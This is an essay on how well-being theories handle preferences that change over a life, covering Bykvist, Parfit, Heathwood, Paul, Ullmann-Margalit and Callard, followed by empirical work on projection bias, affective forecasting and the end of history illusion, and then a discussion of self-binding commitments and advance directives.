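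Bykvist replies that the numbers already include the regret, because they measure how the person feels about a whole life with that regret in it. Subtracting more for the better life they missed would count the regret twice. It would also have strange results. Suppose a man would be neutral about marriage and would rate the single life at 20, whichever he chose. If he were single, however, he would also imagine a third life, perhaps one that nobody could lead, and rate it at 100. If we subtract the gap between his own life and the best one he can imagine, the single life scores 20 − 80 = −60 and marriage scores 0 − 20 = −20. Marriage would then be better for him, even though he would prefer the single life either way, only because being single would lead him to imagine a better alternative.

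This is a good answer as long as the overall rating takes the regret into account. If we asked McKerlie's unfulfilled author how life was going, the reply might depend on whether the unwritten book came to mind.

### The desires in an outcome and the desires one actually has

Judging a choice by what a person actually prefers can imply that each of two options would have been better than the other. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, shows this by imagining a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. If he stays at home and never regrets it, we would conclude that reading gave him the better evening. But if he had gone to the party, he might never have regretted that either, and by the same reasoning the party would have been better.

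Parfit's solution is to compare the preferences he would have in each case. If he would be very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear* but only mildly glad to have gone out, staying at home gives him the better evening.

Heathwood uses Eden Lin's names for the two approaches. A same-world standard evaluates each outcome by the desires the person would have in that outcome, while an actual-world standard evaluates every outcome by the desires the person actually has. He supports the same-world standard with the example of an unfamiliar cuisine. You don't want to try it and prefer your usual food, which barely excites you, but you would love the new food if you tried it. On the actual-world standard, your usual meal is better for you, which is hard to believe.

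An actual-world standard is also useless for making decisions. Bykvist points out that the philosopher would have to know whether he was going to move to Sweden before he could work out whether he should move, and once he knew, there would be nothing left to decide. We could avoid this by using "actual preferences" to mean the ones people have in our world, whatever they might have chosen instead. But then we couldn't compare the lives open to a child who was never conceived, since that child has no actual preferences. We would also be judging the fiddler's life by the tastes of an Oxford philosopher, even if their personalities had nothing in common.

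Parfit and Bykvist both use a same-world standard, but being glad of a choice is different from liking the life it leads to. Suppose the man in the marriage case would rate marriage at −10 and the single life at −30 if he married, but would rate marriage at 5 and the single life at 6 if he stayed single. He would be much gladder of his choice if he married, since he would prefer it to the alternative by 20 points rather than 1, but he would be miserable in the marriage. Bykvist's comparison, 6 for the single life against −10 for the marriage, is the better guide to which life would be good for him.

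### The Brand-New Life

Heathwood illustrates an uncomfortable consequence of same-world standards with a case he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with a career that doesn't interest you and friends you don't want to meet. You could never go back to your old home, work, friends or family. But a drug would gradually make you want everything about the new life and stop missing the old one. Your present life is fine but has some disappointments, and the new one would satisfy far more of the desires you would have in it.

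Hardly anyone with a decent life would consider the offer. Heathwood wouldn't either, but he accepts that the new life would be better for him. An actual-world standard lets us say that your present life is better, but only if you refuse. If you accept, the new desires become your actual ones, so the new life is better.

Heathwood denies that refusing is irrational, because he agrees with Parfit that rationality doesn't require us always to do what is best for ourselves. He leaves open what makes the refusal rational.

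The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a distinction that could answer this. Rebecca Chan separates being the same person metaphysically from having the same practical identity, which is made up of things like core preferences and life goals. She thinks self-interest depends on practical identity. On this view, Pascal's Wager doesn't appeal to an unbeliever's self-interest, because the infinite happiness would go to the believer they had become. You could refuse the Brand-New Life for a similar reason, which is close to Bricker's reply about the pill that would make a man satisfied with anything.

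However, suppose the billionaire will give you the drug whether you like it or not, and you can choose only whether the new life will be contented or full of pain. Most people would choose contentment for their own sake. If the pain would be bad for you, it is hard to see why the contentment wouldn't be good for you.

Another response is to deny that creating a desire and then satisfying it is a gain. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson imagines that he loves his spouse, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and that a pill would replace these attachments with tastes that are easier to satisfy. Unlike the desires of old age, the desires the pill would produce will never exist if he refuses it, so refusing leaves none of them unsatisfied. The essay recommends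 "preference-affecting views", on which it is good to satisfy preferences but neutral to create satisfied ones.

This gives the result most people want about the Brand-New Life. It is harder to explain on this view why trying Heathwood's cuisine would be good for you, because your love of the food would also exist only if you tried it. One could say that you already want to enjoy your meals and the new food is a better way to do that. But it is harder to find an existing desire in children for everything we want for them. Parents who teach a small child to love music are mostly creating a desire they expect the child to be able to satisfy, and they seem to be doing the child some good.

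### Wanting whatever is easy to get

Arneson's pill is an example of a more general objection to desire theory. If all that matters is getting what we want, it seems we could do just as well by changing our desires to suit the world as by changing the world to suit our desires, and changing our desires is often much easier. *The Desire Machine* takes this to its extreme with a device that makes you want everything that happens. Requiring desires to be informed doesn't help, because the pill could also change what a person would want with full information.

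Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, replies that the charge relies on a questionable view of what gives us prudential reasons. His example is Faith, who prefers to become an astronaut but could take a pill that would make her prefer something else. On Dorsey's view, her reasons come mainly from the things that are good for her, not from the total well-being she could reach. Becoming an astronaut is good for her because of her preferences, so she has reason to do it. Taking the pill doesn't achieve any of the things she has reason to pursue. Dorsey calls taking it "aprudent", meaning neither prudent nor imprudent, but he thinks she is imprudent not to become an astronaut.

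Dorsey judges what is good for Faith in the future by the preferences she is going to have, as long as she hasn't yet done anything to alter them. This is why she can't get rid of a reason just by planning to take a pill. But it is little help to the man considering marriage, who will have one set of preferences if he marries and another if he doesn't, with no third set to use as a baseline. Dorsey accepts that when there is no fact about what someone's future preferences will be, what they ought to do may be indeterminate.

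*The Desire Machine* rejects any solution that separates what a person prudentially ought to do from what would make them better off. If well-being depends only on desires, it is hard to see what else could make it prudent to turn down more well-being. Dorsey can answer that the reasons still come from Faith's desires, through the things she wants. But he has to accept that she could do what prudence requires and end up worse off than if she had taken the pill. Like Heathwood, he makes refusing the pill reasonable without showing that refusing would be better for her.

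People also adjust their desires without taking a pill. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has formed it because they couldn't satisfy an earlier one. Jon Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Some adaptation is sensible, as when a mountaineer loses the use of his legs and comes to love chess. Adaptation is more troubling when a girl whose family won't send her to school stops wanting an education. Elster distinguished changes that happen without a person's awareness from those the person deliberately brings about. This doesn't clearly separate the mountaineer from the girl, since he may have come to love chess without trying to.

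With a same-world standard, we can criticise what happened to the girl without dismissing her contentment. Suppose she rates her life at 5 but would have rated an educated life at 8 while living it. Her family has then made her worse off, even though she has no complaint. The standard gives no grounds for criticism only if she has adapted so completely that she likes her life as much as she would have liked an educated one. Anyone who thinks her family has harmed her even then must appeal to an objective good, such as knowledge, or argue that her contentment isn't really her own. Bykvist can accept the argument about her contentment, because his grids include only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic.

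### When one can't know what the outcome will be like

So far, the person choosing has known what each outcome would be like and how they would feel about it. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, considers choices where the person knows neither. In one example, Dracula offers to make you a vampire. A friend who has accepted says that you have to become a vampire to understand the value of being one, and that he is sure you will be happy. But Dracula's bite may have distorted what your friend wants.

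A transformative experience, in Paul's sense, teaches a person something they could learn only by having the experience, just as someone who has never seen colour can't know from a description what light blue looks like. It also changes some of their core preferences. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Many people try to decide whether to have one by imagining life as a parent and comparing it with their life now. Paul argues that they can't make this comparison, so they can't choose rationally in the usual way if they insist on choosing by what parenthood would be like.

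In one of several replies reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman suggests that bringing up a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives a person some idea of what having a child is like. Paul answers that for someone with enough such experience, having a child may not be transformative. This preserves her definition of transformative experience, but it means that fewer people face the problem.

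Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa reply that we can know how good an experience will be without knowing what it will be like. If everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe, it is rational to look. Similarly, in Rachel McKinnon's example, someone who is severely depressed may reasonably decide on a gender transition without knowing what life afterwards will be like, because staying as they are is so bad.

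Paul responds that people who rely on such evidence are no longer choosing based on what the experience would be like. She thinks choosing authentically means assigning the value yourself, not taking it from others. She makes the related objection that Pettigrew's method of averaging treats a person's future selves as if they were other people.

The mystery box is nevertheless a strong reply to the claim that such choices can't be rational. On Bykvist's standard, a prospective parent can choose rationally without knowing what parenthood feels like. They need to know only how much they would favour a life as a parent while leading it, and other parents' reports are evidence about that. The reports may mislead, because parents can confuse loving their child with liking their life, but this is a reason to ask better questions. Paul's remaining point is about authenticity. Someone who has a child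 because a survey predicts satisfaction may be choosing rationally and still feel that the decision wasn't theirs.

### Big decisions

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised the problem of changing preferences before Paul. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021), on Oxford University Press's blog, illustrates the comparison with a trip to the supermarket. Planning the week's shopping is a medium-sized decision, and weighing costs and benefits suits it well. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is a small decision, and we simply pick one because there is nothing to deliberate about.

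A big decision changes what Ullmann-Margalit calls the rationality base, the beliefs and desires a person uses to make decisions. Someone who knowingly makes such a choice is "opting". She thinks we can't opt rationally, because any calculation would have to use the outlook that the choice will replace, but she hopes we can at least opt reasonably.

Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as all his friends had. He eventually had a child and became just as boring as they were, but he was happy. As Old Person, he didn't want New Person's preferences, but as New Person he has them and approves of having them. She asks who is in a position to say whether he opted correctly.

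Her argument assumes that a rational choice needs one fixed set of preferences. Neither Bykvist's diagonal nor Pettigrew's average makes that assumption. Under the diagonal, having the child was better for this man if he now likes his life more than he would have liked it without the child. Old Person's dread of becoming boring doesn't count against that, although he could still have had good reason to act on it. Big decisions also rarely change all of a person's preferences. After having a child, people still dislike toothache and usually still want money and friends, so they can use those constant preferences to reason about the choice.

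One practical approach is to take small steps, as Ullmann-Margalit discussed with Cass Sunstein. A couple can live together before deciding whether to marry. But small steps change people too. Having coffee with someone isn't transformative, nor is having dinner with them later, yet years afterward the two people may find that love has changed what they care about. Ullmann-Margalit calls being transformed in this way, without facing the decision, "drifting". Small steps help only if people stop from time to time to ask where they are going, and by then their values may have changed.

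### Working towards a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks Paul and Ullmann-Margalit focus too much on the moment of decision. In *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that people usually acquire new values through a long process in which they take an active part. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to value classical music. She doesn't enjoy it much yet, and may have to bribe herself to stay awake. She sees enough value in the music to have a reason to take the class, but she needs the class because she doesn't yet value the music fully.

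Callard calls the student's reason for taking the music class "proleptic". She acts on what she knows is a partial grasp of a value. She expects that when she understands the music better, she will also better understand why the class was worth taking. Callard distinguishes this from ambition, as when a student takes the class to impress rich friends. He already knows exactly what he wants from it, and it need not change his values.

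This explains why learning to love music is so different from accepting the Brand-New Life, even if both end with the person having new desires that are satisfied. The student is trying to see what is good about music, and her growing appreciation guides each further step, whereas the drug would produce the same contentment whatever the new city was like.

But people can also aspire to things that aren't worth valuing. A cult recruit may begin with a vague sense that the leader has something to teach, work hard to see it, and end up completely convinced. He too will think he now understands why he joined. Callard can say he was mistaken because there was no value there to learn, but a desire theorist can't say this so easily, since on desire theory nothing is good for him independently of his attitudes. The student can't rule out at the start that she is like the recruit. She can ask people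 who love the music without having been taught to, and notice whether she hears more in it as the weeks pass. If she hears nothing new by the end of term, she has some reason to stop. The reluctant father had no such trial period, and he didn't aspire to become boring.

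## How well people predict their later wants and values

Philosophers usually stipulate what the people in their examples will want. Nagel's adventurer knows at twenty that he will prefer a quiet life at seventy, and the man choosing between two jobs knows how his later self would rate each. Real people have to guess. A woman of forty deciding where to live when she retires may be wrong about whether she will change, assuming that she will always love the city when in fact she will tire of it. She may be wrong about the direction of the change, expecting to want more company as she gets older but coming to want less. Or she may be wrong about how her new life will feel, rightly foreseeing that she will want to live alone in the country but wrongly expecting to be lonely there.

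### Tastes

People who shop for food when they are hungry tend to buy too much. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) argue that this is one case of a general tendency to exaggerate how closely our future tastes will resemble our present ones. They call it projection bias. In the simplest version of their model, a person's prediction is a mixture of how much they will really value something and how much they would value it in their present state:

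predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

The number α ranges from 0, for someone who predicts their later tastes perfectly, to 1, for someone who assumes their tastes won't change. Suppose a hungry man is buying a pastry to eat after a large lunch tomorrow. It would be worth 10 to him now but only 2 then. If his α is 0.4, he predicts that it will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2. If the money is worth 4 to him, he will buy the pastry and regret it tomorrow.

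He correctly expects to want the pastry less tomorrow but underestimates how much less. The model can therefore describe people who underestimate a change, but not people who expect a change in the wrong direction.

The model fits an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998) well. They asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Some were hungry when they chose, and others had just eaten. Some would receive the snack at a time of day when people are usually hungry, and others just after lunch. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

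| | Will be full | Will be hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Full when choosing | 26% | 56% |
| Hungry when choosing | 42% | 78% |

Both groups took into account how hungry they would be when the snacks arrived. But the workers who were hungry when they chose picked more unhealthy snacks for either delivery time, even though that hunger would have passed by then.

Evidence from real purchases supports the same conclusion. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied orders for cold-weather items and whether buyers returned them. They estimate that if the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability of a return rises by 3.95%. Returns are a better test than orders because if a cold day merely reminded people that they needed a coat, they would order more coats but have no special reason to return them. The effect is small,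 though, and cold days may also attract more impulsive buyers.

Cars offer a similar test because people keep them through many seasons. Records of more than 40 million American vehicle sales show that convertibles sell better in unusually warm weather and four-wheel drives sell better after snow. Projection bias would explain this, but so would the simpler idea that a warm day draws a buyer's attention to the open roof without changing what they believe about their future tastes. Sales figures alone can't separate these explanations because they don't include buyers' predictions.

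Kahneman and Snell (1992) asked people to predict how their liking for a food and a short piece of music would change, then had them eat that food and listen to that piece every day for about a week. The predicted changes were almost uncorrelated with the actual ones. Many people disliked plain low-fat yoghurt at first and expected to like it even less, but they tended to like it more over the week. This is a worse failure than projection bias, because they expected to change and got the direction wrong. The study was small and tested trivial tastes, but people also get used to a job or a town through repeated exposure.

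More recent data show that ordinary preferences can change within two weeks. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026, *HorizonBench*) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to set realistic rates of change for a test of AI assistants. In each of seven surveys, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated those preferences on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they rated the same preferences again. Of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings, 17.5% were followed by a change of at least three points in two to five of the six preferences. With a threshold of two points, the figure was 45.7%.

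How often people change therefore depends heavily on what we count as a change. The calculation also leaves out events that were delayed or cancelled, so it doesn't show how many ratings would have changed anyway. The participants were unusual, since almost all were under forty and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. But they forecast their own ratings for every later survey, and anyone can use the released data to test projection bias directly. If Loewenstein and his co-authors are right, the forecasts should vary less from survey to survey than the ratings that followed.

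### Feelings after large events

Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings affective forecasts. The best-known finding about them is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect us. Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting tenure or being refused it. The professors expected a large difference, but former assistant professors who had been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had received it. The researchers suggest that people overlook their own ability to explain away bad news and make the best of it.

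Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) asked 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22 to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The lottery winners averaged 4.00, the paralysed group 2.96 and the comparison group 3.82. The paralysed group was clearly less happy than the comparison group, though writers often cite the study as proof that people adapt to anything. Nobody had measured the paralysed group's happiness before the accidents, so the study can't show how far it fell or recovered.

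Riis and colleagues (2005) gave 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to record their mood at random moments for a week, so the results didn't rely on general impressions. The two groups' moods were about equally good, but healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to feel far worse.

Lucas (2007) used German and British panel data on the same people before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the sample and the severity of the disability, and recovered little in the following years.

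These results are compatible. Healthy people can overestimate the misery of an illness even if it does lasting harm. The studies also measured different things, mood from moment to moment and satisfaction with life as a whole. A patient may be in a good mood for most of the week and still rate their life as a whole lower than before. For a desire theorist, that overall rating is closer to what matters. Someone who is cheerful on dialysis may still want very much to be free of it, and a forecast could be right about that desire even if it overestimated their unhappiness.

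Researchers disagree about how much of the impact bias comes from the wording of the questions. Levine and colleagues (2012) point out that a typical study asks people to imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and predict how they will feel in general. With the event in mind, people may think they are being asked how they will feel about the loss. When they are asked after the election how they feel in general, their answers also reflect the rest of their lives. Levine's group found that people exaggerated much less when both questions were clearly about feelings towards the event. Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied that the bias also appears in studies that ask the same clear question both times.

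The disagreement affects how we should use the forecasts. People may be fairly good at predicting how bad they will feel when they think about a loss, but poor at predicting how rarely they will think about it. Someone deciding whether to accept a risk of disability needs to know what most days would be like, and their forecast of that is probably too gloomy.

### The end of history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people are too confident about what they will value later. In their view, people of every age recognise that they have changed a great deal but wrongly believe that they have now more or less finished changing. Values might seem easier to predict than tastes or feelings because people tend to think of them as part of who they are.

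The researchers recruited most of their participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about four-fifths were women. In the study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and pleasure. Half then rated them again as they would have done ten years earlier, and the other half as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared people's predictions with the recollections of people ten years older, so the change that thirty-year-olds expected by forty was compared with the change that forty-year-olds reported since thirty.

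At each age, people expected less change than those a decade older reported. The standardised difference was 0.46 for values, 0.14 in a study of personality with 7,519 people, and 0.19 in a study of preferences with 7,130 people. Participants in the preferences study said whether their favourite music, food, holiday, hobby and best friend had changed or would change. The difference was smaller among people over fifty, at 0.34 for values and 0.08 for preferences.

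In another study, researchers tried to show that the mistake costs people money. Some of the 170 participants said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform this week. The amounts were hypothetical, and the gap may partly reflect bands getting worse over a decade, as well as listeners losing interest in them. But someone buying a ticket ten years ahead should allow for both.

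### Why comparing age groups is not enough

In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) objected that the study relied on people's memories instead of measuring change. If forty-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed since thirty, the thirty-year-olds' predictions could be right. The two groups also lived through different decades, so a war or a recession might have changed the older group's values even if the younger group never goes through anything similar.

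Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated the objection about memory, which is partly why they asked about best friends, since few people would wrongly remember having had a different one. They also compared their personality results with an American panel, the Midlife in the United States survey (MIDUS), which had tested 3,808 adults twice about ten years apart. The panel's two sets of scores agreed at 0.52, on a measure where 1 means no change. In their own study, present and remembered personality agreed at 0.51, but present and predicted personality agreed at 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but to predict too little. The researchers did not make a similar check for values.

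Even this comparison can make people seem to underestimate how much they will change. When people take a personality test twice, their answers differ a little because of mood and carelessness as well as real change. Rating present and future personality in a single sitting introduces less of this noise, so the panel would show more "change" than the predictions even if everyone had predicted perfectly.

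Another difficulty is that the researchers measured only how far each rating would move, not whether it would rise or fall. Suppose the importance I give to security is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 points over the next decade. "No change" is a sensible forecast because it is the average of the two possibilities, but it is certain to understate how much I will change. A person who knows they will change, but has no idea in which direction, can therefore get the same result on this measure as someone who expects to stay the same.

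People may expect to change without knowing in which direction, so Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people only how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change. The gap between reported and predicted change remained, so uncertainty about direction can't be the whole explanation, though this version again depended on memory.

### Following the same people

The better test is to record people's predictions, wait, and ask the same people again. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) did this in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, following 155 American students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. They measured personality and the same ten values, and also tested the second group with a quiz.

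Averaged over all the measures, people predicted much less change than occurred, by 0.72 standard deviations. They also remembered less change than had occurred, by 0.51, contrary to the suspicion that memory exaggerates change. The original comparison between prediction and memory therefore probably understated the error in prediction. In these panels, predicted and remembered change differed by only 0.18.

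However, noise in the answers may account for some of the 0.72. Answers to the longer of the two personality questionnaires were more consistent when people retook it after two weeks than answers to the shorter one, and the longer questionnaire was the only measure that didn't show the general pattern.

People also predicted improvements more accurately than declines. They expected to improve and rarely expected to get worse. In the first group's personality scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, those who declined had predicted an average rise of about 4 points but fell by about 12, while those who improved had predicted a rise of 8 and rose by 13. Molouki and colleagues conclude that people neglect the possibility of decline. The comparison exaggerates this a little, because if everyone predicts a modest improvement, those who get worse will necessarily make larger errors.

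The words "improvement" and "decline" need care when applied to values. The study counted a rise in the importance of nearly every value as an improvement because a separate group of 100 people had said they would welcome it. In the second study, participants judged their own changes, and the results were similar. But someone may see caring less about achievement as a decline before it happens and as a relief afterwards. So when people overlook a decline when predicting their values, it may be one that only their earlier self would regret.

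Another dispute is whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used three waves of the MIDUS survey, about nine years apart. In the second wave, 2,390 adults rated their present lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years. Only 36% expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Younger and middle-aged people were usually too optimistic, and older people too pessimistic.

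The original researchers, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), analysed the same survey and reached the opposite conclusion in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*. They found that, on average, people expected 0.15 points less change than they experienced. They argued that a stable average hides rises and falls that cancel out. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) repeated the calculation in their own sample and got almost the same result, with an expected change of 0.82 points and an actual change of 0.97. But when they took direction into account, they found that people had expected 0.26 points more improvement than they got.

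Both sides are right about the figures. More people underestimated the amount of change than overestimated it, but those who underestimated it were still a minority of the sample. A gap of 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 10 is also very small. For someone planning their life, young people's excess optimism and old people's excess gloom probably matter more.

Neither side discusses a problem with the survey's wording. Respondents rated what they expected their lives to "be like", from the worst life possible to the best. A man of thirty-five who expects to be running a village shop at forty-five might rate that life a 4 because it seems dull to him now, even if he knows he will enjoy it. In the terms of the attitude matrix, his rating reflects his present attitude to a later period, whereas the follow-up survey records his later attitude to that period. The two ratings can therefore differ even if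 he forecast everything correctly.

### How general the illusion is

The gap between remembered and expected change is not universal. In the four studies reported in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change than they remembered, including in their basic values, but Chinese participants expected about as much as they remembered. The British participants also felt more distant from their past selves, and both groups used this feeling of distance to judge how much they had changed. According to The Psychologist, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura also found cultural differences when they compared about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and American adults. These results count against the idea that people always underestimate change when they look ahead, but they don't show which group's predictions were more accurate.

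Some of the gap between expected and remembered change may reflect good judgement. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, people aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years, but didn't expect to become more so in the next ten. This roughly matches how these traits develop on average, with more change in youth than afterwards. But that pattern doesn't explain why people over fifty also expect less change than older people remember. A belief that is accurate for the average person can also be wrong for a particular individual.

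In the largest recent study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much people in general change on 25 characteristics between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared the answers with data from eight panels covering 166,971 people in four countries. Participants rated personality traits among the most stable characteristics, but traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, and often more. For example, conscientiousness was about half a standard deviation higher at 90 than at 15, and openness to experience was about half a standard deviation lower.

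The study compares rankings, so it shows that people underestimate changes in personality relative to other changes, but it can't show that they underestimate the total amount of change. It also concerns traits, which are patterns of behaviour and feeling that can change while a person's values stay the same. For example, a man can become less sociable without caring any less about his friends.

### How stable values are in adulthood

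There is less evidence about values themselves. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured 20 values in 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. The more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be. Strong personality traits, however, were no more stable than moderate ones.

This makes the illusion less alarming. A study that averages over ten values gives a change in a value someone barely cares about the same weight as a change in their most important one. If most of the change is in minor values, people could underestimate how much they will change overall and still be right about what will matter most to them. But two years is much shorter than the fifty between Nagel's young adventurer and his older self, and a general tendency towards stability doesn't rule out a religious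 conversion.

The panels that Wright's group analysed also include one measure close to a value, the importance people give to religion. On average it rose by about a third of a standard deviation between the ages of 15 and 90, and it fluctuated the least of the 32 characteristics measured. But as Quoidbach's group stressed in the dispute about life satisfaction, an average can stay steady while many people change in opposite directions. In this case, some people may become devout while a similar number lose their faith.

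### Which philosophical positions need accurate forecasts

A theory of what is good for a person can be true even if nobody can predict what that good will be. If Bykvist's diagonalism is correct, a quiet old age is good for the adventurer as long as he favours it at the time, even if nobody expected him to. Concurrentism doesn't require prediction either. But people need to forecast their later wants when they use these theories to make choices.

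Hare's rule depends on forecasts more than most rules do, because it tells people to set aside what they now want for the future and go by what they will want then. Someone who wrongly expects their tastes to stay the same can follow this rule sincerely and still serve only their present tastes.

Pettigrew holds that a person needs reasonable credences about their later values, which let them allow for being unsure. They can still go wrong by being too confident that their values won't change. In the earlier example of the man with two job offers, his past, present and future selves have weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. He now rates travel at 8 and the settled job at 5. If he knows that his future self will rate travel at 3 and the settled job at 7, the settled job wins by 5.9 to 5.4. With an α of 0.5, he will predict ratings halfway between his present and actual future ones, 5.5 for travel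 and 6 for the settled job, and travel will win by 6.4 to 5.5. Any α above about 0.18 reverses the decision.

The biased calculation gives the same totals as a perfect forecast would if half of the future self's weight were moved to the present self. We couldn't tell from his choice alone whether he cares less about his future self or has misjudged what that self will want. Pettigrew permits people to give the present self extra weight, but doing so by accident is hard to defend.

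When a choice will change what a person wants, the most damaging mistake is misjudging how each life will seem to the person living it. Bykvist's unmarried man has to estimate how much he would favour marriage while married, and research on adaptation suggests that he shouldn't rely on imagining it. This supports Paul's doubts about imagining unfamiliar lives and makes other people's reports more valuable. In the 2013 personality data, people's accounts of the past ten years matched the amount of change in the American panel better than their predictions did. A thirty-year-old could therefore learn more about how much they are likely to change by asking forty-year-olds how much they have changed than by trying to predict it themselves.

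The simplest present-aim theory gives later desires no weight of their own, but people who follow it often need to predict those desires for practical reasons. In MacIntosh's example, a later desire for children would ruin a demanding career. Harman's reasoning about being glad tomorrow also starts from a prediction, which is fairly safe for an evening's work on a paper because she has spent many such evenings before.

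The evidence also affects the test for whether a desire is conditional on its own persistence. People who can't really believe they will change may answer too quickly that they would still want the thing after a change of heart. The same doubt applies to treatment wishes people write down years before an illness.

Viganò's position requires the least foresight. To protect a later self's health, income and basic freedoms, people only need to know that they might change, not how. Her advice becomes more attractive the worse people are at predicting their later wants and values. But keeping options open takes time and money, and Lake's results suggest that people are less likely to abandon the values they care about most. An athlete who lives for her sport has some reason to expect that she will still care about it in two years, but much less reason to expect that she will at fifty.

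## Past commitments, advance directives and dementia

People who expect to change their minds sometimes try to stop the change from having any effect. They can't act in their later self's place, so they give instructions to someone else, such as a spouse or a doctor. If they do change their minds, the spouse or doctor has to choose between the old instructions and the new request.

### The nineteenth-century Russian

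Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his later self. In middle age he does lose them and asks her to revoke the document.

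Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from their promises to him, whatever their terms. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares this to the case of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The exception is when something clouds a person's judgement. If I promise never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg for them, your begging doesn't release me, because addiction is affecting your judgement. But nothing clouds the landowner's judgement, so on this view his wife is free to consent.

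She could accept all this and still feel bound. If she made the promise to the young man she married, who no longer exists, nobody can release her, just as nobody can release us from a promise to help a friend's children once the friend has died. Parfit thinks talk of earlier and later selves can express a truth, because the psychological connections between them can weaken over the years. But people can't use it to escape blame whenever they like. If a man says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, others can more plausibly reply, "It was you". The wife, by contrast, sincerely finds it more accurate to divide her husband's life in two.

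But if the landowner is a different person from the young socialist, it is less clear that the young man had any right to give away the estates. He had not yet inherited them when he signed, and they may belong to the later man once the ideals are gone. If they are the same person, he was entitled to give the land away, but he is also entitled to change his mind.

The example also draws some of its force from what the peasants would gain. Suppose instead that a young reactionary makes his wife promise never to let him give away his land, and he becomes a socialist in middle age. If we think she may break this promise, her duty in the original case probably comes from the benefit to the peasants, or from a belief that her husband has changed for the worse, rather than from loyalty to his earlier self. In the later version of the story, the young man calls his later self "corrupted", which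 makes these explanations harder to separate. Even if she owes him loyalty, keeping the promise may not benefit him.

### Self-binding in psychiatry

Parfit's other example of clouded judgement is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. Psychiatrists and lawyers have turned this idea into the self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract. It lets someone with an episodic illness such as bipolar disorder consent in advance to compulsory admission and treatment during a crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign it, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it covers.

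Suppose that whenever a woman becomes manic, she feels wonderful, refuses treatment and spends her savings. After each recovery, she wishes that somebody had stopped her. Her case for binding herself with an advance directive is better than the Russian landowner's, because her values before and after the episode agree, while he never returns to the ideals for which he bound himself. Once she is well, she can also say whether the doctors did what she wanted and change the directive if they didn't.

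Self-binding directives are hard to time because doctors have to act early in an episode to prevent harm, when the patient may still be able to decide. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this as the main concern about using them. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that such contracts are usually meant to apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. A competent patient who refuses treatment is more like a general who changes plans and orders a retreat than like Odysseus, who lost his judgment when he heard the Sirens.

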